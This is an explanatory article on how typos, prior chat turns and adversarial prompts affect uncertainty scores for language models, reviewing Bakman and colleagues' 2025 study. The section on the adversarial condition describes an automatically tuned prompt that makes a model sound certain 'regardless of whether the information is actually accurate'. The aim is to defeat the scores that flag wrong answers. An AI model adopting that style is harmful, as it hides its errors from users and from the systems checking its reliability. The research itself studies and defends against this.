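# How typos, chat history and adversarial prompts affect uncertainty estimates for language models

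## What is an uncertainty score, and what would make it robust?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. People ask chatbots built on these models for facts, calculations and medical advice, and some of the answers are wrong. An uncertainty score is a number, computed from the model itself, that estimates how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. A person or a system can use it to treat doubtful answers differently.

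Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores and have mostly tested them on short, clean questions asked one at a time. Real queries contain typos, arrive mid-conversation, and occasionally include text telling the model to sound certain. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) compares 19 scoring methods under all three conditions. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing how the scores work, what makes one good, and what it means for a score to stay good when the input changes.

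### Why the answer itself is not enough

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. A common test question asks on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first aired. A model that never stored this fact can still name a plausible station in a sentence that reads just like a correct answer. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, trace them to biases in the training data, ambiguous questions, and the tendency of models to produce coherent text without evidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that models often make these errors in an authoritative tone.

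Bakman and colleagues define an uncertainty score as a function $U(x, \hat y)$ that takes a query $x$ and the model's answer $\hat y$, both sequences of tokens, and returns a real number. A useful $U$ gives low values to answers in the set $Y$ of correct answers and high values to the others. Confidence is the same estimate with the direction reversed, usually from 0 to 1, so that high values mark answers that are probably right. This definition of uncertainty excludes tools that search the web or consult documents. Such tools may also catch errors, but they measure agreement with an outside source, whereas an uncertainty score uses only the model's probabilities, activations or outputs.

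Wang and Zhang write that a chatbot can use an uncertainty score to decide whether to decline to answer, look up the information, pass the query to a stronger model or refer it to a human expert. Each option requires a threshold above which the system treats an answer as unreliable. Some methods score the query rather than the particular answer, so every answer to the same query gets the same score. Bakman and colleagues still count these as uncertainty scores, because any single answer is suspect when the model is uncertain about the query.

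### Four families of methods

The simplest probability-based method averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. For an answer with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$,

$$\ell(\hat y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x),$$

where $s_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The negative of $\ell$ is an uncertainty score. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, put it on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking $1 - \exp(\ell)$. The division by $L$ is there because probabilities multiply. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.35, which would make a long answer look shaky merely for being long, while the normalised value stays at 0.9. Normalising does not settle the matter, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026),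 a survey, still describes the measure as length-biased.

A deeper trouble is that one meaning has many wordings. Asked who wrote *1984*, a model may spread its probability over "George Orwell", "Orwell" and "Orwell wrote it", and each of these then looks less certain than the meaning they share. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by sampling several answers to the same query and grouping them by meaning. A separate language-inference model checks each pair, and two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each cluster. In the version that Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use, the score for $M$ samples in $K$ clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ is

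$$U_{\mathrm{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{M} \log \hat p_k(x), \qquad \hat p_k(x) = \sum_{y \in C_k} p(y \mid x).$$

Bakman and colleagues weight every cluster equally instead of by its size, so "semantic entropy" can refer to slightly different quantities in different papers. Bakman and colleagues also classify semantic entropy as a probability-based method, while Goloburda and colleagues call it a hybrid because it uses agreement as well as probability.

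Consistency-based methods drop the probabilities and look only at how far the sampled answers agree. The idea is that a model which has learned a fact will keep producing it, while one that is guessing will produce different guesses. If $s_{ij}$ measures the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty of answer $i$ is its average dissimilarity to the others:

$$U_{\mathrm{cons}}(x, \hat y_i) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (1 - s_{ij}).$$

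An answer that matches three of four other samples and contradicts the fourth scores 0.25. Other members of the family apply linear algebra to the same table of similarities. One of them, Self-Detection, paraphrases the question five times and measures how widely the answers vary. All of these methods miss the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Internal-state methods compute the score from values inside the network. SAPLMA, a well-known example, takes the activations at the answer's last token (the vector of numbers one layer produces there) and feeds them to a small classifier. Its confidence is $g_w(h(x, \hat y))$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $g_w$ is the classifier, a neural network whose weights $w$ are learned from answers labeled right or wrong. Bakman and colleagues trained theirs on 13,000 labeled answers from two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia questions)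 and GSM8K (school-level math word problems). Some internal-state methods need no labels. Attention Score, for example, computes a determinant from the matrices that record how strongly each token attends to earlier ones.

Self-checking methods ask the model about its own answer. P(True) shows the model the question, some sampled answers and the answer under review, asks whether that answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token "true":

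$$U_{\mathrm{P(True)}}(x, \hat y) = 1 - P(\text{“true”} \mid x, \hat y, \text{samples}).$$

Verbalised confidence is cruder. The prompt asks the model for a number $v$ between 0 and 100, and the uncertainty is $1 - v/100$. In a variant, a second model infers confidence from hedging words such as "probably". Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training rather than the model's real chance of being right, which makes such scores sensitive to the wording of the prompt. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompting does not consistently remove overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

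The methods differ a good deal in what they require.

| Method | Family | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | probability-based | token probabilities | none |
| Semantic entropy | probability-based | token probabilities | several sampled answers, plus a language-inference model |
| Agreement among samples | consistency-based | text only | several sampled answers, plus a similarity model |
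| Classifier on activations | internal-state | the network's activations | labelled answers for training |
| P(True) | self-checking | the probability of one token | a second query, plus sampled answers |
| Verbalised confidence | self-checking | text only | a second query, or one more line in the first |

Limited access to a model often rules out some uncertainty scores, however good they are. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text and, in some cases, token probabilities. Tao and colleagues have no token-probability results for the Claude and DeepSeek models they tested, and Bakman and colleagues could not run any of their three internal-state methods on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI does not publish.

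### Two ways for a score to be good

Suppose a model answers a few hundred questions, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and a method assigns each answer a confidence. Ranking, also called discrimination, measures whether the right answers got higher confidence than the wrong ones. Calibration measures whether the confidence values are correct as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right.

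The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out, one moves a cut-off through all confidence values and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area underneath has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

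$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Bakman and colleagues describe the goal of an uncertainty score in a similar way, as maximising the chance that, of two randomly drawn question-answer pairs, the first is right, the second is wrong and the first has the lower uncertainty. With accuracy $p$, that chance equals $p(1-p)$ times the AUROC, so it cannot exceed 0.25 when half the answers are right, or 0.09 when 90% are. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ removes this dependence on accuracy and leaves the AUROC.

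The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, measures ranking by what a system would gain from it. Drop the most uncertain answer, then the next, and so on, and plot the accuracy of what remains at each step. PRR compares the area under that curve with two reference curves:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

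Dropping answers at random gives a PRR of 0, and dropping every wrong answer before any right one gives 1. A score that ranks answers worse than chance gets a negative PRR. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve once 75% of the answers are gone, reasoning that no real system would reject everything. Bakman and colleagues don't mention a limit, so PRR values from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

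For calibration the standard measure is the expected calibration error, ECE. It sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Lower is better, and 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

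An example with four answers shows the difference. Two are right, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.6 and 0.3. In all four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence, so AUROC is 1, the highest possible score. Dropping the least confident answer raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.67, and dropping the next raises it to 1, where it stays. No other order would raise accuracy faster, so PRR is also at its maximum of 1.

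Mean confidence, however, is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.625, and only half of the answers are right, so the scores are too high on average. With all four answers in one bin, ECE is 0.125. With ten bins of equal width, each answer has its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and ECE is 0.325. Four answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference shows how much the choice of bins can matter in small samples.

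A score can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe one that assigns confidence 0.6 to every answer of a model that is right 60% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same if every confidence rises by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

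Tao and colleagues found the same split in real models. Across 80 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, ECE and AUROC were at most weakly correlated. When asked to state its confidence as a number, Phi-4-reasoning had a low ECE of 0.075 but an AUROC of only 0.578, not far above chance. GPT-4.1-nano, scored the same way, had a much higher ECE of 0.243 but a much better AUROC of 0.712. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports models that have high ECE even though their confidence separates right from wrong answers well.

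Any score can rank answers, but ECE makes sense only for scores that can be read as probabilities. A mean log-probability of −1.3 or a semantic entropy of 0.8 is not an estimate of how often the model is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, noting that stated confidence is often off-scale and that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. Fitting a curve to labelled examples can convert a raw score into a probability, but ECE then measures the calibration of the score and the curve together. Much of the literature reports only ranking, including the robustness experiments of Bakman and colleagues, who measured PRR.

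### How well the scores do on ordinary queries

Even without typos or hostile prompts, uncertainty scores on factual questions are useful but well short of reliable. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for such questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85, across methods and models. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher, which they say no current method reaches on knowledge-heavy tasks.

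Goloburda and colleagues compared families of uncertainty scores by putting 539 factual questions to five models. They wrote the questions, each with a single correct answer, and had people check them. Averaged over the models, PRR was 0.556 for the length-normalised probability score (which they call perplexity), 0.589 for semantic entropy, 0.511 for plain agreement among samples and 0.611 for verbalised confidence. Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, did best at 0.644. The families differ modestly, but the differences between models can be much larger, most clearly for verbalised confidence, where PRR was 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.855 for GPT-4.1. These models also differ in accuracy, at 68.6% and 94.8% respectively.

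All of these figures fall when questions allow several correct answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. On such questions, PRR dropped to 0.429 for semantic entropy and to 0.262 for verbalised confidence. Semantic entropy does worse because a model that knows both factions will sometimes name one and sometimes the other, and the method counts this variation as uncertainty. The type of question alone can therefore make a score much less useful, even without typos or adversarial text.

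Repeated sampling seems to be worth the extra computation for larger models. On the multiple-choice questions that Tao and colleagues used, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817 when uncertainty was measured by agreement among samples, compared with 0.149 and 0.688 for token probabilities and 0.228 and 0.689 for a stated number. At 8 billion parameters, agreement led the stated number by only 0.734 to 0.712 in AUROC. At 0.6 billion, the stated number was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.526. Over all 80 models, hedging words as rated by a second model had the best ECE and AUROC among methods that need only one answer. The prompt had told the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that wording is a poor guide to truth. Part of the result may also be an artefact, because small models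 often ignored the required format, the rating model tended to mark such answers as uncertain, and many of them happened to be wrong.

Labelled training data also help. In Bakman and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B, the best method reached a PRR of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on GSM8K, while the best method that did not learn from labelled answers reached 0.68 and 0.59. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.77 against 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.69 against 0.64 on GSM8K. However, the two methods that learn from labelled answers were trained on examples from the same two datasets, so their advantage partly reflects familiarity with the type of question. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers trained on model activations generalised poorly to new material.

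In tests by Tao and colleagues, models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than models that do not, and slightly better at ranking their answers. But a poorly chosen score can still be badly calibrated on reasoning answers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports average ECE values between 32.7% and 42.4% for standard confidence scores computed over the full text of a reasoning answer. Its own method, which counts the tokens on which two models strongly disagree, reduces the average to 13.0%.

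No family of methods is consistently best. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, across four models and four dataset settings, and none came first in every case. The models in the detailed comparisons above date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the exact values may not carry over to current systems.

### What robustness means

A query transformation changes a query $x$ into a query $T(x)$ that has the same set of correct answers, $Y$. Examples include misspelling "capital" in a geography question, putting an old exchange about the weather in front of it, or adding an instruction to answer with conviction. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines the same idea in terms of meaning, where a perturbation preserves semantics if it leaves the plausible interpretations of the input about as likely as before.

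Small edits to a question, or the removal of context, can change the correct response. Replacing one letter can turn a question about Iran into one about Iraq. Goloburda and colleagues deliberately cut key details from their clear questions until nobody could answer them without more information, so the right response became a request for clarification. If such changes slip into a robustness test, the grader marks answers against the wrong key, and the resulting errors are wrongly attributed to the uncertainty score.

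Let $D$ be a dataset of queries $x$ with correct answers $Y$, and let $D^* = \{(T(x), Y) : (x, Y) \in D\}$ be the same dataset with a proper transformation $T$ applied to each query. A score is robust to $T$ if it performs about as well on $D^*$ as on $D$. There is no agreed tolerance for "about as well". Bakman and colleagues ran each experiment five times and compared means and standard deviations.

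A robust uncertainty score must have stable performance, though the score for an individual query may well change. If a misspelt name makes the model guess, its uncertainty should rise. Hiremath and Hiremath formalise the worrying case, in which a harmless change shifts the model's answers considerably while its uncertainty stays low.

A robustness test has to measure ranking and calibration separately, because a transformation can damage one without damaging the other. *Calibrated?* (2026) tested models on medical questions after adding the patient's sexual orientation or religion where neither was clinically relevant. AUROC fell by up to 3.68 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and rose for GPT-5.1. The paper cautions that a model's ranking may hold steady or even improve while its probability estimates become miscalibrated.

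Applying $T$ can change the model's answer as well as its score. The model reads $T(x)$ and writes a new answer $\hat y'$, and the method computes $U(T(x), \hat y')$ rather than re-scoring the old answer $\hat y$. If a model gets 80% of its questions right with an average confidence of 0.80, and typos lower its accuracy to 70% without changing its confidence, a calibration gap of ten percentage points opens even though the scores are the same. To isolate the effect on the score, an experimenter can hold the answer fixed and compare $U(x, \hat y)$ with $U(T(x), \hat y)$, at least for methods that score a given answer. This comparison is useful for diagnosis, but it leaves out the change in the answer, which affects a chatbot's users.

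For this reason, every ranking or calibration figure should be reported with the model's accuracy before and after the change. AUROC can stay the same while a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. If a cut-off accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones regardless of the input, about 10% of accepted answers are wrong when the model's accuracy is 80%, and about 22% when it is 60%. The number of answers included in the calculation matters too. Bakman and colleagues leave out questions that the model refuses to answer, and Tao and colleagues had to discard 17% of responses on average because their software could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. If a transformation makes refusals or malformed answers more or less common, the figures before and after it are based on different sets of questions.

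## What happened when all three changes were tested side by side?

In a study published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025, Bakman and colleagues put the same questions to the same models in four ways: unchanged, with typos, after an earlier conversation, and with a prompt demanding confidence. They computed the same uncertainty scores each time, so differences between the conditions can't come from different datasets or scoring methods. Most scores ranked answers about as well with typos or neutral history (earlier exchanges that are unrelated to the question and don't press the model to change its answer) as without them, but ranked answers worse with the confidence-boosting prompt. However, the three changes differed greatly in severity, and the experiment measured only ranking, not calibration.

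### The models, the questions and the 19 scores

The two models were Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Each answered 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from GSM8K. A typical TriviaQA question is "How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose?" A typical GSM8K problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. GPT-4o-mini graded both models' answers, including its own, against the reference answers. The results are averages over five runs.

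All 19 scores ran on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini. Seven are probability-based. Besides the length-normalised log-probability and semantic entropy, they include variants that give some words or some sampled answers more weight than others. MARS, for example, replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted product,

$$\bar P(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)^{w_l},$$

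where the weight $w_l$ is larger for tokens that do more to answer the question. In "George Orwell wrote it", the name should count for more than the last two words. SAR weights tokens by their importance to the meaning and also favours sampled answers that resemble the others. LARS leaves the formula to a small neural network, which takes the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities as input. The team trained it on 18,000 labelled examples.

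Another seven scores are consistency-based, and six of these start from a table of similarities between sampled answers. Kernel language entropy (KLE) turns the table into a matrix $K$ whose diagonal entries sum to 1 and computes $-\mathrm{Tr}(K \log K)$. This equals $\log 5$, about 1.61, for five answers with nothing in common, and falls as the answers agree more. Eccentricity uses eigenvectors derived from the same table to represent each answer as a point in space, and measures how far the points lie from their centre. The seventh score, Self-Detection, compares the answers the model gives to different paraphrases of the question.

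The remaining five are the three internal-state methods and the two self-checking methods, P(True) and verbalised confidence. INSIDE, one of the internal-state methods, measures how widely the activations at the last token of each of five sampled answers are spread.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library by much of the same team, reports exact figures for 12 of the 19 scores on the unchanged questions, using the same two models and datasets. Its best values agree to two decimals with the best single-method values in the transformation study, so its figures are probably a good guide to how the scores performed before any change.

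| Score | Family | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | probability-based | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.686 |
| SAR | probability-based | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.724 | 0.512 |
| Semantic entropy | probability-based | 0.652 | 0.417 | 0.673 | 0.464 |
| MARS | probability-based | 0.635 | 0.488 | 0.668 | 0.480 |
| Eccentricity | consistency-based | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
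| KLE | consistency-based | 0.596 | 0.296 | 0.635 | 0.349 |
| Self-Detection | consistency-based | 0.590 | 0.090 | 0.587 | 0.421 |
| SAPLMA | internal-state | 0.726 | 0.642 | – | – |
| INSIDE | internal-state | 0.478 | 0.354 | – | – |
| Attention Score | internal-state | 0.092 | −0.024 | – | – |
| P(True) | self-checking | 0.485 | 0.307 | 0.509 | 0.636 |
| Verbalised confidence | self-checking | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.740 | 0.369 |

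*PRR on unchanged questions, from Yaldiz and colleagues.*

These starting values matter for judging robustness. A score with a PRR of 0.7 can fall much further than one near 0, which can look stable only because it never ranked answers well. Self-Detection has a PRR of 0.090 on Llama-3-8B's mathematics answers, barely better than dropping answers at random, so the fact that typos don't make it worse is a poor reason to recommend it there.

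### What the experimenters changed

To simulate a chat history, Bakman and colleagues put three other questions before the current one, each with a response sampled from a model. These questions came from the same dataset in the similar condition and from a different domain in the dissimilar condition, where a trivia question might follow three mathematics problems. None of the earlier turns disputed an answer or repeated a falsehood to get the model to accept it, although some of the sampled responses were presumably wrong.

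For typos, they replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one character at random. A further test made two such edits per question.

In the adversarial condition, the researchers put an instruction before the question, and the instruction differed between models. For Llama-3-8B, they used a short hand-written instruction to be confident, avoid hesitation and answer directly. They took this "confidence booster" idea from work by Sakib and colleagues on misinformation, and expected it to disturb token probabilities, sampled answers and internal states.

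For GPT-4o-mini, they ran an automated search that started from the Llama prompt. They asked a language model to tune the prompt so that the target model would be confident when wrong and unconfident when right, without changing its accuracy. In each round, the tuner proposed a new prompt, and they tested it on 150 questions from TriviaQA's training set. They then gave the tuner the model's accuracy and the performance of three uncertainty scores: length-normalised log-probability, Eccentricity and KLE. After 15 rounds, they kept the prompt that had worsened the scores' performance most. It told the model to present every answer as beyond dispute, in emphatic language and without any sign of doubt, "regardless of whether the information is actually accurate".

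The tuner's instructions also named a main tactic, making the model sound highly confident in everything, so the search covered variations on one kind of attack. Nobody tried the reverse, a prompt that makes a model doubt its correct answers.

### Which scores held up

Adding three earlier exchanges before the question lowered PRR little or not at all for most methods. The only exception Bakman and colleagues name is Attention Score, which had almost no ranking ability to begin with. That score adds up one logarithm per token, so if the sum includes the prompt's tokens, a longer input could shift it whether or not the answer is right.

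Chat history sometimes helped when it was similar to the question. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, three earlier mathematics problems raised the PRR of probability-based scores. The team compares this to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task or format from examples in its prompt. The scores had room to improve on these problems. SAR, for instance, started at 0.512, compared with 0.724 on trivia. So scores don't necessarily work best on isolated questions, which most studies use.

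Typos had little effect on most methods, and a second typo did not change that.

The boosting prompt lowered PRR across datasets, most of all for probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini. Consistency-based scores held up better than the other families. This difference is more convincing because two of the three scores that guided the prompt search, Eccentricity and KLE, are consistency-based, so the search was partly aimed at damaging them. It isn't conclusive, because the search could have selected a prompt mainly for its effect on the log-probability score, and it ran for only 15 rounds.

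The study shows these effects as bar charts without printed values, so their size is hard to state exactly. Small differences between bars may also be noise. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and a score has an AUROC of 0.80, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of about 0.014 in that AUROC. Using the same questions before and after a change reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, since the model writes new answers each time. "Little effect" therefore means no large effect, and a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC could easily go unnoticed.

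### A random typo against a selected attack

The experiment supports the claim that an adversarial prompt chosen for the harm it does affects uncertainty scores more than a typical typo. Because the typo wasn't selected in the same way, the comparison doesn't establish that adversarial text is inherently more harmful than typos.

One typo is a very small change. The TriviaQA question "David Lloyd George was British Prime Minister during the reign of which monarch?" has 80 characters, and the name takes up only 18 of them, counting spaces. If every position is equally likely, more than three quarters of single edits leave the name intact, and most models can handle "Ministre" without difficulty. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), which measures task performance rather than uncertainty, changes one, four and seven characters per question. Someone typing quickly on a phone may well make more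 than two mistakes in a long message.

Random edits can also change the correct answer, which a query transformation must not do. In Natalia's problem, deleting the 4 from "48" changes the right total from 72 to 12, but the grader still checks answers against 72. Bakman and colleagues mention no rule to protect digits. Only two of the problem's 155 characters are digits, though, so about 1% of single edits would change a number here, and a few percent would in problems with more or longer numbers. These edits would add some noise but wouldn't explain the overall result.

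The prompt for GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, was the most damaging one found in 15 rounds of search. The team chose it on training questions and measured the damage on separate test questions, so luck in the selection should not have inflated the result. The prompt also lowered PRR on mathematics problems, although the search had used only trivia. A like-for-like comparison would either search for the most damaging typos in the same way or use confidence-boosting phrases that ordinary users write.

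The Llama-3-8B result is useful because its prompt did not come from an automated search. It is little more than an instruction to write in a clear, confident style, which a company might reasonably give its own chatbot. The study describes the damage as greatest on GPT-4o-mini, which implies milder losses on Llama-3-8B. But the models received different prompts, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini is more vulnerable or its prompt was a stronger attack. Testing both prompts on both models would have settled this with little extra work.

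A control prompt would also have helped, such as an instruction of the same length asking for a polite tone. Without one, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from demanding confidence and how much from adding any instruction about style. The extra length is probably not the cause, because three worked mathematics problems are much longer than either boosting prompt and did little harm.

### What a stable PRR can hide

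PRR depends only on the order of the scores. In the calibration example above, the two right answers had confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and the two wrong ones had 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose a boosting prompt cuts each answer's distance from full confidence by 60%. The right answers rise to 0.96 and 0.88, and the wrong ones to 0.84 and 0.72. The order hasn't changed, so PRR is still 1, but mean confidence has risen from 0.625 to 0.85 while only half of the answers are right. A chatbot that accepts answers with confidence above 0.65 would have accepted only the two right answers before the boost but would accept all four after it.

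This limits both the reassuring results and the alarming one. Typos and neutral history left the ranking mostly intact, but they may have shifted the values. Consistency-based scores kept more of their ranking ability under the boosting prompt, but the prompt could have made sampled answers agree more often on all questions, which would make every answer look more reliable. The study separately tests how well thresholds carry over from one dataset to another, but it does not combine that test with typos, history or adversarial prompts.

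A stable PRR also doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. Bakman and colleagues chose PRR partly because its scaling makes it less sensitive to the balance of right and wrong answers. The tuner received accuracy figures during the search, but the study doesn't report accuracy on the altered test questions. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in their prompts, suggests that such losses are likely. Typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models in that test.

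Excluding refusals complicates the comparison further, because a prompt that forbids hesitation may well turn refusals into guesses. Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 630 of the other 900 right. With the boosting prompt, it answers all 1,000 and guesses correctly on 10 of the 100 it used to decline. Accuracy among the counted answers falls from 70% to 64%, and those answers now include 90 more errors. PRR may rise if the guesses receive low confidence, since they are then easy to reject, but it falls if they receive high confidence. There may have been too few refusals to matter, but without the counts one can't separate this effect from a change in how well the score ranks the original 900 answers.

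### Which question went into the scoring prompts?

The prompts for P(True) and verbalised confidence show the model the question again, along with its answer. Bakman and colleagues print both templates, but the slot marked "question" could hold either the original question or the altered one with the boosting text still attached.

If the self-checking template contained the original question, the boosting text could affect the scores only through the answers it had produced. If it contained the altered question, the model was told to be confident and then asked to estimate its confidence. The study's formal definition applies the score to the altered query, which suggests the template contained the altered question, but the published templates don't confirm it. A real chatbot could be built either way, so the result for self-checking methods is difficult to apply without knowing which version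 the study used.

Self-Detection compares the answers a model gives to paraphrases of a question. A paraphrase will probably correct any typos, and it may also drop an instruction to sound certain. Some of the method's robustness could therefore come from rewriting the input rather than from comparing the answers.

### Two models from 2024

The two models tested, Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, are small and date from 2024. Unlike many current models, neither reasons at length before answering. Bakman and colleagues say they tested only two models because they had limited computing power (the Llama experiments alone took about 800 hours on A100 graphics processors), and they ask others to repeat the work on stronger ones. The code is public, but there seems to be no published replication on models from 2026, although one may exist.

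Newer models could be more or less affected by these changes. A model that corrects misspellings more reliably should give steadier scores under typos, while one that follows instructions more closely might comply more fully with an order to show no doubt. The available evidence on newer models concerns accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as open models did when the testers altered words or added context. That gives some reason to expect that typos and added context still cause errors despite progress since 2024, but it doesn't show whether such a model's uncertainty scores would rise on the questions it gets wrong only after these changes.

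## Do typos and other harmless changes of wording make the scores less reliable?

A few typos barely affect how well uncertainty scores rank answers, but they make the underlying probabilities slightly worse. Heavier noise does more damage, mostly by causing wrong answers, only some of which the scores flag. Nearly all of this evidence concerns typos that a reader could easily correct. Typos that change the meaning of a question are a separate problem, because they should raise the uncertainty.

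### How a model reads a misspelt word

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model receives these tokens rather than individual letters. A common word such as "capital" is usually a single token, but the tokeniser may split the typo "captial" into fragments such as "capt" and "ial". The model then has to work out the intended word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

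A typo therefore changes both the text and how the tokeniser divides it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing typos with prompts that keep the same text but divide it into different tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested the division alone by giving models GSM8K problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, still solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% normally. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Accuracy fell sharply only in the smallest models, with Qwen3-0.6B dropping from 58.9% to 24.0%.

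The team then inserted an invisible character after every visible one, a method they had designed to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. The word "the" became six tokens, half of them meaningless. The share of problems solved fell from 94.4% to 88.5% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, from 95.6% to 57.5% for Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode, and from 93.6% to 10.0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Some models handle noisy text partly by writing out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B tried this in about two thirds of its responses and got 49.6% of those right, compared with 33% of the rest. But Zhuo and colleagues argue that much of the cleaning happens earlier, while the network processes the input, which they call implicit denoising. When the model rewrites a problem, it produces "the" as one token instead of copying the three letters separately,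 even after an example that spelled out the clean text letter by letter.

Length also matters, whereas a simple rule such as "skip every second character" would work equally well at any length. With reasoning off, putting irrelevant background text with the same noise in front of the problem cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to as little as 5.2%. The same background without noise made almost no difference. The activations for clean and noisy text stayed fairly similar in most layers, and some attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) attended mainly to the real characters.

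This is suggestive, but Zhuo and colleagues leave open how the parts of the network combine to recover the text and how training produces the ability. They also tested only inserted characters, whereas people often drop or swap letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) offers partial evidence about where the repair happens. In every model it examined, many of the neurons it links to typos are in the middle layers, and it suggests that these neurons use the wider context. Many are also in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and in the early layers of Gemma 2 models.

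When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. The tokeniser often merged the "A" with neighbouring characters into a different token, and forcing every character into its own token removed this extra loss. A typo could mislead a model in the same way, by producing a token that belongs to another word.

None of these experiments measured uncertainty, so they don't show whether it rises when a model only partly recovers a word, or stays low when the model recovers the wrong one.

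### Typos and the quality of probabilities

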